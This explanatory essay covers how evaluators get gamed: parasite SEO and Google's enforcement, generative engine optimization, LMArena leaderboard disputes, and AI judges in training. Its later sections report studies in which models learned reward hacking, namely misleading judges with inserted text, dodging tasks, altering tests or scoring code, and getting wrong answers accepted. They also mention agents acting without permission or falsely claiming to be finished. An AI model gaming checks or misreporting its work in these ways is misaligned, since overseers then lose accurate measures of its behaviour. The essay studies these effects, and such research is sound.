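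Search engines give more weight to some sites than others, partly based on what those sites have published before. A new page on a well-known newspaper's site can therefore outrank the same page on an unknown site. Some established sites make money from this by publishing other companies' pages for a fee or a share of the commissions, a practice known in the trade as "parasite SEO".

Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content and links. Readers take the content for the site's own, and the ranking system treats it that way too. This is an unusually clear case of gaming because the content ranks higher than it would elsewhere without being any better.

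Bevendorff and colleagues saw signs of the same business from outside. Magazines were the most common new entrants to their list of frequent results, which they took as a hint that running a low-quality review section beside a site's main content pays well. Some spam sites in their data had probably been bought or hijacked after earning a good reputation under earlier owners.

Google announced a policy against "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May. Its staff reviewed sites by hand and imposed "manual actions", which push the offending section down the search results or remove it from them. Forbes took down its coupon directory in May, and its consumer-finance section, Forbes Advisor, fell far in the rankings in September, according to PPC Land.

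At first, publishers could defend a sponsored section by showing that their own editors supervised it. In November 2024, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* removed that defence. Google had reviewed licensing deals, joint ownership and similar arrangements, and concluded that a publisher's involvement did not change whose content it was or why it was there. Freelance articles and affiliate links remained acceptable as long as they were not meant to exploit the site's ranking. Enforcement later reached Europe, where search consultants quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* saw coupon sections on publishers' sites drop out of the results in several countries.

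Publishers objected that Google was punishing an ordinary source of income. News organisations have long sold sponsored sections and earned commissions on reviews, and a manual action could wipe out one of those businesses almost overnight (Stanciuc, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, 2026). The European Publishers Council complained to the European Commission, according to *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (The Next Web, 2026).

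On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to deal fairly with businesses that depend on them. The Commission was investigating whether the demotions restricted publishers' freedom to run a legitimate business and work with outside content providers, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Google called the inquiry misguided and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim.

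Google offered concessions in May 2026 and changed its enforcement on 30 August. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions no longer affect what people in the European Economic Area see but still apply everywhere else. For European searchers, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Eligible sites can also take a dispute to mediation. Reuters reported in *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* that the Commission welcomed what it called the "repeal" of the policy and said it would monitor the replacement. In its announcement, Google did not say that the inquiry was over, which the Commission had aimed to finish within twelve months.

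Ranking the section separately may be the better remedy even without the legal pressure. A manual action requires a reviewer to decide whether a publisher meant to exploit its standing, which the two sides dispute. Separation removes the advantage the section gets from the rest of the site, whatever the publisher's motive. Similarly, ETS trained its human markers to give memorised text no credit and no penalty. PPC Land notes that a coupon section could rank equally low under either remedy. Google had been separating some sections since at least 2024, but it has given no figures on how much traffic they keep or how long the process takes.

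The established sites in this dispute gain by selling access to something they own that the ranking system rewards, and they don't need to know more about the system than anyone else to do it. The first page of results has a limited number of places, so each rented page that climbs pushes another one down. Google argues that the losers are smaller sites competing with their own content, and says many of their owners support the policy. Lars Lofgren, a content strategist, accused Brussels of defending large publishers' spam revenue while ignoring the independent sites that Google's own ranking changes had wiped out. Both claims are plausible, but neither is supported by a measurement of which pages lost their places and whether they were better than the pages that replaced them.

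### How a page gets into an AI answer

AI answer engines, such as ChatGPT when it searches the web, give the user a written answer with citations instead of a list of links. The engine retrieves a set of pages and passes them to a language model, which selects what to use. A page can therefore go uncited either because the search doesn't retrieve it or because the model cites other pages instead.

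*GEO* (2023) proposed "generative engine optimization", which means editing a page so that it gets more space in such answers. As an answer has no first or tenth place, the paper needed a new measure of success. It counts the words in the sentences that cite a source and divides them by the length of the answer. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets half its words. A second version gives earlier sentences more weight, because readers pay more attention to them:

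visibility = sum of (words credited to the source × position weight) ÷ total words in the answer

For example, an answer might have four sentences of 20 words each, with each sentence given 80% of the weight of the one before it. The first sentence cites site A, the second cites A and B, the third cites B and the fourth cites C.

| Site | Words credited | Share of words | Share adjusted for position |
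|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 37.5% | 35% |
| B | 30 | 37.5% | 26% |
| C | 20 | 25% | 13% |

A and B get the same number of words, but A scores higher because the answer cites it first. The measure records only prominence, so a site can score well with a false claim, and a high score doesn't mean that anybody visited the page.

*GEO* tested several kinds of edit, including adding statistics, making the prose more fluent and stuffing in keywords from the search. It found that edits could raise visibility considerably and that pages lower in the search results gained most. This suggests that small sites could make up for a low ranking by writing in a way that the model is more likely to quote.

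Arithmetic can explain part of such a pattern. A page that goes from 4% of an answer to 8% doubles its visibility, while a page that starts at 40% and gains the same four points improves by only a tenth. The shares of an answer also can't add up to more than 100%, so when one page gains share, the others together must lose it. An experiment that edits one page at a time therefore can't show what would happen if all of them were edited.

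### Whether the edits work

*C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested page-editing methods across several tasks and subjects, with different numbers of sites using them. Most of the methods were largely ineffective, contrary to what earlier papers had reported. Moving a page higher in the list of sources the model reads, as traditional SEO already tries to do, helped much more. As more sites adopted a method, the overall gains shrank.

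If this is right, a low-ranked page is at a disadvantage in AI answers mostly because of its rank, and rewriting the page will not fix that. The sites most likely to appear in AI answers would be those that already do well in ordinary search, including any that rent space on a trusted domain.

A more recent test partly contradicts this, suggesting that rewriting can sometimes matter. Kong, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands, used five existing methods to rewrite their product descriptions and reviews, and published the results as live web pages. With one method, CORE, ChatGPT put the product first in 82.5% of cases when the candidate pages came in random order.

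The order of the candidates also mattered. CORE won first place 73.8% of the time with the pages in one fixed order and 93.8% of the time with the order reversed. If each brand counts once, 16 of the 80 won or lost first place because of the page order rather than their text, which fits the result in *C-SEO Bench*.

The test conditions also favoured the rewriting. ChatGPT chose from a list of candidate pages, so those pages did not have to compete with the rest of the web. The invented brands had no reputation for the model to weigh against a well-written page. Kong and colleagues also rewrote the reviews as well as the descriptions, but a real shop that rewrote its customers' reviews would be deceiving people.

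Rewriting tools may have another advantage when the ranker is a language model. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* cites research in which language models used as rankers favoured documents written by language models, just as screening models favoured model-written résumé summaries.

Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. Rewritten pages will be hard to police for the same reason polished abstracts are.

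### When every site does it

A small example shows why sites may keep paying for a method that helps none of them in the end. Four shops sell the same kind of headphones, and an answer engine ranks their pages by score. First place is worth $1,000 a month in sales, second $500, third $300 and fourth $200. An agency charges $100 a month for a rewrite that adds 7 points to any page's score but doesn't change how useful the page is.

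| Shop | Original score | Income with no rewrites | Income if only D pays | Income if all pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | $1,000 (1st) | $500 (2nd) | $900 (1st) |
| B | 78 | $500 (2nd) | $300 (3rd) | $400 (2nd) |
| C | 76 | $300 (3rd) | $200 (4th) | $200 (3rd) |
| D | 74 | $200 (4th) | $900 (1st) | $100 (4th) |
| Total | | $2,000 | $1,900 | $1,600 |

When only D pays, its score rises to 81 and it moves from last place to first. It gains $700 a month after the fee, and the other three lose a total of $800. A study that edited only D's page would correctly report that the method works very well for low-ranked sites.

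When all four shops pay, their scores are 87, 85, 83 and 81. Shoppers see the same ranking as at the start, each shop is $100 worse off, and the agency collects $400.

A and B can't just stop paying. If B alone gave up the rewrite, its 78 points would put it last, and its income would fall from $400 to $200. A shop that had never heard of the agency would be in the same position, so the rewrite has become a kind of entry fee. But D gains nothing from its subscription, because it comes last either way. If D cancels, C is safe in third place without a rewrite and can cancel too, followed by B and then A. D can then return to first place by paying $100. In this example the spending never settles, and the agency keeps finding customers.

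The return to the starting order depends on the rewrite adding the same number of points to every page. If weaker pages gained more, as *GEO* found for pages edited one at a time, some would stay ahead even after everyone had adopted the method. Universal adoption could also leave readers better off if the edits made pages clearer or added accurate figures. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) measures how useful the engine's answers are as well as how visible each page is. A rewriting method that raised both would be worth paying for even if every shop used it.

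## Public leaderboards for AI models

Outsiders found that Meta had entered 27 versions under code names on the best-known ranking of AI models in a single month, shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Such counts are rarely possible in SEO, where outsiders can seldom tell how many versions of a page an agency tried before one ranked first.

The ranking began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project with academic backing. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. In January 2026, LMArena announced it had raised $150 million from investors.

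Members of the public vote on these leaderboards, and a statistical formula turns their votes into ratings, so the judge is not an AI system. It isn't perfectly fixed either. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that voters' standards rise over time. But the same companies return month after month, and there is at least a partial record of how many tries each one took, which none of the earlier cases offers.

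### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a question, and the platform picks two models to answer it, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The platform reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Averaging each model's wins would reward whichever model met weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, a method familiar from sports rankings, which gives every competitor a strength:

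P(A beats B) = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each win rate equals odds of 1.5 to 1, and the odds multiply, so A should beat C by 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if the two have never had a battle. Arena publishes the strengths on a chess-style scale where odds of ten to one equal 400 points, so a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points.

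The leading models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the top model won only 58% of the time against the model in 20th place. That is a lead of about 56 rating points, or three points per place. Arena lists a model only if it has at least 1,000 votes, according to the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A rating has a standard error of roughly 11 points with 1,000 votes and roughly 6 with 3,000, so luck alone can move a model several places.

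### Twenty-seven tries

The count of Meta's attempts comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined records of two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, the companies and laboratories that enter models. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

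Providers could test unreleased models on the site under code names, and the public vote data excluded battles involving them. Between January and March 2025, the researchers sampled battles on the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model consistently named the same provider, they counted it as that provider's. Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are approximate. The researchers found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the small company Reka and none from universities. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The sample included the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta may have been testing more models than usual.

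A provider saw its variants' scores and did not have to publish them. It could release the highest-scoring variant and drop the rest, which is best-of-n selection. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 variants before releasing one publicly, which ranked second.

Singh and colleagues called this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena rejected both charges in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that large laboratories entered more models because they built more. It added that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

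Anonymous testing was public knowledge. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, quoted the policy on it that April, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* advertised more than 300 pre-release tests. But the passage Willison quoted doesn't mention testing many variants of one model, and in its reply LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that every provider could do so. A small laboratory could have read the rules without realising that 27 tries were possible. The nine Cohere tests are also weaker evidence of equal access than they seem, because at least four were apparently part of the researchers' own experiments on the value of private testing, which Cohere had never used before.

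### Luck and learned style

A variant can score highest because of luck in the votes or because people prefer its answers. To isolate the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same image-reading model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

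LMArena objected that the margins of error around the first two scores overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. That is correct, but a provider that publishes only the higher score exploits that noise. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

The two sides also disagreed about how much testing many variants raises a score. In the first version of their paper, Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate a gain of about 100 points. LMArena replied in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation merely drew scores from a bell curve, and that the width chosen for the curve determined the result. The researchers then reran it with simulated battles and got a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in the revised paper still gives 100 points for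 10. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two simulations measure different things. LMArena simulated identical entries, so its 11 points come entirely from luck. The standard errors above give a similar figure, about 14 points for the best of 50. The researchers simulated variants that also differ in real appeal, so part of their 50 points, and probably most of it, would remain after further voting.

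LMArena defended that lasting gain, telling critics that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing", as The Decoder reported. The Llama 4 launch shows why others disagree. Meta entered an experimental version of its Maverick model that differed from the one the public could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard separately.

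If voters really did like the experimental model's answers, collecting more votes would not have corrected its rating, because a vote records only which of two answers a visitor preferred. A held-out check was needed to test whether the preferred answers were also more accurate or more useful, and neither side provided one.

### More battles, more data

Every battle also gives the provider a real user's question, which it can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in about 34% of battles on its busiest day, while no model from the nonprofit Allen AI ever exceeded 3.4%.

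Private variants also bring in data. When the researchers increased the number of variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best. It also objected that the paper put open-source models at only 8.8%, when its own statistics showed open models at 40.9%. The difference comes mostly from how the two sides labelled models. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

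To find out how much the data helps, the researchers trained a small Cohere model three times, for the same number of steps but with different shares of Arena conversations. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.

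| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena pointed out that no human voted in this test, so it doesn't show how a rating on the live site would change. Singh and colleagues think the flat exam scores suggest that the model adapted to the Arena without getting better in general. That is possible, but the model may also have learned to answer people's questions better, an improvement that a multiple-choice exam would hardly detect.

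The evidence that old questions help predict new ones is firmer. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. A provider with a large sample of one month's questions has therefore already seen some of the next month's.

### Models that stop appearing

Arena can't keep every old model in circulation. By April 2025 it had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of 243. This happened to somewhat fewer proprietary models (80%) than open-weight (87.8%) or fully open-source ones (89%).

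A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked while it was active. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that retired early would have got little credit for excellent Russian. Removing a model can also distort the ratings of those that remain, because the formula still uses its old battles. The researchers simulated four models while the mix of tasks changed, and removing one halfway through changed the final order. They did not measure how much removals had changed the real ranking.

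On this point LMArena mostly gave way. It promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones.

### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By October 2026, Arena had adopted one of them in full.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the provider sees private results, and it can withdraw a model during testing |
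| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | No limit except the system's capacity |
| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Give extra battles to models with uncertain ratings | Usually equal chances for all public models, with adjustments for user experience and "leaderboard integrity" |
| List all removed models | A public list of retired models |

In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still listed extra battles for new and leading models as an example of such adjustments, but the later text drops the example. Unequal exposure affects the ratings less than it used to, because Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Unequal exposure matters as much as ever for training data, and Arena still shares conversations from private tests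 with the providers.

Two other changes address the Llama 4 episode more directly. A provider that wants an early score for a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until retesting is complete. A company can still tune a model to voters' taste, but it must then release that same model to its customers.

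The other change is that since September 2025 Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. Hays and colleagues, who have no stake in the dispute, agree that fresh votes remove the benefit of a lucky private test if the private votes don't count towards the ranking. Arena's policy doesn't specify whether they do. If Arena pools old and new votes, a lucky lead of 13 points from 3,000 private votes would still be about 8 points after 2,000 fresh ones. Arena now also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, which should discourage readers from giving such a lead much weight.

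Even when ratings use fresh votes, a provider can publicly release several near-copies of one model and advertise whichever ranks highest. In a simulation by Hays and colleagues using Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026, a single extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. They propose that each provider rank its own models in advance, so that no model can score higher than any model its provider ranked above it.

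Suppose two copies of a model score 1,205 and 1,195. If the provider ranked the luckier copy first, its best score is 1,205. If it ranked the other one first, both copies end up with 1,195. The provider can't know in advance which copy will be luckier, so on average it gains nothing from the second copy. The researchers acknowledge that a provider might still rank its models dishonestly, for example to keep an unlucky flagship from lowering the score of an open-weight model that could lead the open-weight ranking.

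### Leaderboards with a language model as judge

Collecting enough votes on a new model can take weeks, so developers also use leaderboards where a language model is the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives each model 805 instructions, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 compares every answer with a reference answer.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested this judge with a "null model", which gave the same meaningless reply to every instruction. Its win rate was 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, against 57.5% for the best verified real model. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, against 82.6 for the best real model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 8.96. The researchers prepared the replies without using the benchmarks' questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the trick.

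The null model result is dated because the judge is three years old, and it supports only a level-one claim. Anyone who read the model's answers would have rejected the entry. A provider that adjusted the length and tone of its answers to suit the judge would gain less, but nobody would notice.

Leaderboards overstate their leaders' scores even when every provider enters once and follows the rules, because the top score is the highest of many noisy ones. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they found that luck had raised the leaders' scores by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

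On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the researchers attribute 0.9 points of that to luck. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. A provider that made several attempts privately and submitted only the best would add more luck to its score.

Arena has begun to use AI judges. In October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index, which tracks how often AI agents fail in ways such as acting without permission or claiming to have finished a task when they haven't. Since 17 November, language models from several laboratories have reviewed each sampled session in full, and a session counts as a failure only if most of them agree, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Measured failure rates generally rose after the change, but the ranking stayed much the same.

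### When systems build in the judge

An AI judge can lose its value even if nobody tries to cheat. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026) explains how this can happen with search systems that use a language model to write answers from the documents they find. Researchers first check that an LLM judge's ratings match those of human assessors on existing systems. Developers then find the same kind of judge useful inside their products, where it can reorder search results or select training data. Soon the leaderboard is full of systems that have already used a similar judge, and nobody has checked whether the judge's ratings still match human ratings for those systems.

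The products do improve, and Dietz cites studies in which human assessors confirmed it. But the improvement is larger in the judge's scores than in people's assessments. In the earlier example of an essay writer who keeps the best of five drafts, the score rose by 3.5 points, but only 1.55 of those points reflected real quality. A rival who improved real quality by 2 points without consulting the grader would serve readers better but rank lower. In a more extreme example from Dietz, BM25, an old keyword-matching method, would get a perfect score if researchers defined the relevant documents as its top 20 results.

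She sets four conditions for trusting an LLM judge:

- The systems it scores don't share its model family, its prompts or its training signals.
- It answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall mark.
- It works from material that people have prepared, such as lists of facts a good answer should contain, and that a language model couldn't guess from the question alone.
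- In every evaluation cycle, people check it again on current systems.

An organiser can arrange the last three, though Dietz admits that people find it increasingly hard to prepare material that a language model can't guess. The organiser can't control whether the systems are independent. Dietz also expects little from technical safeguards such as panels of judges or varied prompts, because developers can build those into their systems too. She adds in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, from the University of New Hampshire, that judges from different companies have learned from much the same text.

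Dietz's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's experiments, and she doesn't measure how far any leaderboard has drifted. But her reasoning applies to Arena's new panel of judges. A developer could rent similar models and train an agent until those models approved of its sessions. If the agent stopped acting without permission, users would benefit. If it merely learned to describe its actions in terms the judges accept, only the index would improve.

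Her remedy depends on human judgment, which she says developers can't build into a system in the same way. Arena's history suggests they can come fairly close. Providers receive conversations from their private tests, and under the policy in force in 2025 they could request a share of the votes on their models. They can train a model on those votes to predict what voters will like. Her last condition is therefore the most important, because a developer can't train on votes that nobody has cast yet.

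## Reward models and AI judges used in training

Developers can also use an AI judge to train a model. The model writes answers, the judge scores them, and a program adjusts the model so that it scores higher next time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran this loop for up to 1,200 rounds of at least 1,024 answers each. One judge scored more than a million answers in about five days. No test taker or job applicant gets nearly as much practice, so training shows how far adaptation to a fixed evaluator can go.

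### How training uses a judge

A language model can answer the same question in many ways because it chooses each word from several possibilities. *Reinforcement learning* changes how likely each answer is. In the version Liu and colleagues used, the model writes eight answers to a question. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Anything that reliably raises the score becomes more common, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

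A program can check arithmetic against an answer key, but medical advice and essays have no such key, and people are too slow and expensive to mark a million answers. Some developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments on pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that people prefer one answer to the other, much as in Arena's ratings. Other developers use a general-purpose language model to mark the answers, often with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question.

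The score from a reward model or an AI judge only approximates what people want. AI researchers call gaming the score *reward hacking*. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a model settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

### The rise, the peak and the fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the foundational study, done at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments to measure true quality would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then tuned a language model to score well with a proxy, holding back the gold model to check the results.

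They tuned it by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-n selection. To track how far the answers had moved from those the starting model usually gave, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it depends only on the number of attempts:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gold score followed these curves:

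best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Scores are measured relative to the starting model's average. The constant α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast gaming reduces the gain. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n selection and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond that point, more tuning makes the answers worse.

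The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25. Its proxy scores are assumed to be 1.2 × d, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d.

| Attempts (n) | Distance (d) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
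| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

In this example, the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of four, but its proxy score is four times as high. The researchers chose the real formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the data to n = 60,000.

Luck and a constant style bias can't explain the fall. In the earlier example of the best of five drafts, they made the gain look larger than it was, but choosing by score never made the essay worse. Gao and colleagues derive a similar split between quality and noise, and conclude that something else must cause the fall. Their main explanation is that the proxy was trained on ordinary answers. If the longer ones were usually better, the proxy rewards length, even in answers far longer than any it was trained on.

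One of their examples also shows a weakness of the method, which is that the gold model can score a wrong answer above a right one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", the best of 100 was about a tornado, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

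### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of collecting more human judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplied one, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew very slowly with more data, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, ten times as many comparisons raise the KL divergence that a developer can safely allow by only about 2.3.

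Training on rubric scores produces the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they checked it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per word. On a separate set of medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why their scores moved in opposite directions.

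A better judge delays or weakens the effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked on an outside medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the model was still improving when training ended. A panel of three leading models also checked the rubric criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one.

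The rubric can be at fault even when the judge applies it correctly. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving things out. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. These are AI judgments, though the panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with one another.

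Liu and colleagues found a more troubling exception to the usual curve when they compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that reason in writing first. Models trained with the first kind followed the usual curve, and larger judges only delayed the fall. Models trained with the reasoning judges kept scoring higher with the gold judge too, which would normally count as real improvement.

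When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it had learned to consistently avoid the task and add text that misled the judge. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this trick did not stop it. The same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold once models could manipulate a judge. A held-out check by another AI model is therefore weak evidence unless somebody also reads the answers.

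### Wrong answers that pass

School mathematics allows a stricter check because each problem has one correct answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer such problems and then judge its own answers, both without the answer key. Two rounds of training, each on 128 questions, made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A program compared the final answers with the key.

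The judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key, and accuracy rose slightly without inflating the judge's pass rate. This suggests that rewarding the judge's score, not the training method, caused the inflation.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason first, it started at 84% correct on a related set of problems, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 points. The gap was small partly because accuracy was already high and a judge can't pass more than 100% of answers. The danger is greatest on tasks that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks developers most want it to improve on.

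The wrong answers also transferred to judges that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |

The model had therefore found more than a quirk of its own judgment. Zhou concludes that such judges measure how plausible an answer looks and share many blind spots. However, gaming was not inevitable. In a repeat with Gemma as both writer and judge, the pass rate became inflated in only three of five runs.

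Choosing among finished answers had a similar effect without any training. When a judge picked the best of 16 programs written for each coding problem, the gap between the share of programs it passed and the share that actually worked grew from 20 to 59 points. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Judges with an answer key

An AI judge is harder to fool when it is given the correct answer. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) gave four models a reference answer to each question and asked whether a response matched it. They tried long-winded responses, vague ones that hedged between several answers, and ones that contradicted themselves. These tactics mostly lowered the scores.

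Hedging succeeded less often under strict marking. On a set of difficult science questions, it turned a fail into a pass in fewer than 10% of cases when the grader could answer only yes or no. When the grader could give partial credit, hedging raised the score at least slightly in 13% to 49% of cases. One small grader, Gemma 2 2B, was an exception and gave suspiciously high marks, occasionally to every response in a group.

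But Khatore and colleagues used fixed prompts, so their tactics did not adapt to the grader as reinforcement learning does. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judge also had a reference solution, yet training collapsed because the model began producing very short replies that contained no solution but could still earn a reward. A reference solution that protects well against a few simple tricks is less effective against a program that keeps searching until it finds an exception.

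Replacing the AI judge with a simple rule removes some of these exceptions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that models learned to exploit an AI judge specially trained to check mathematics, while a rule-based checker remained stable. But models can still exploit some checkable tasks. NIST describes models that altered the tests or scoring code for programming tasks, or looked up the answers online.

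Zhou's most successful remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer the whole time, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. This result comes from 128 problems that the judge could nearly always solve. On the coding problems, the method made the weakest judge slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also depends on having a single answer to write down, which an essay does not have.

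### Adding judges

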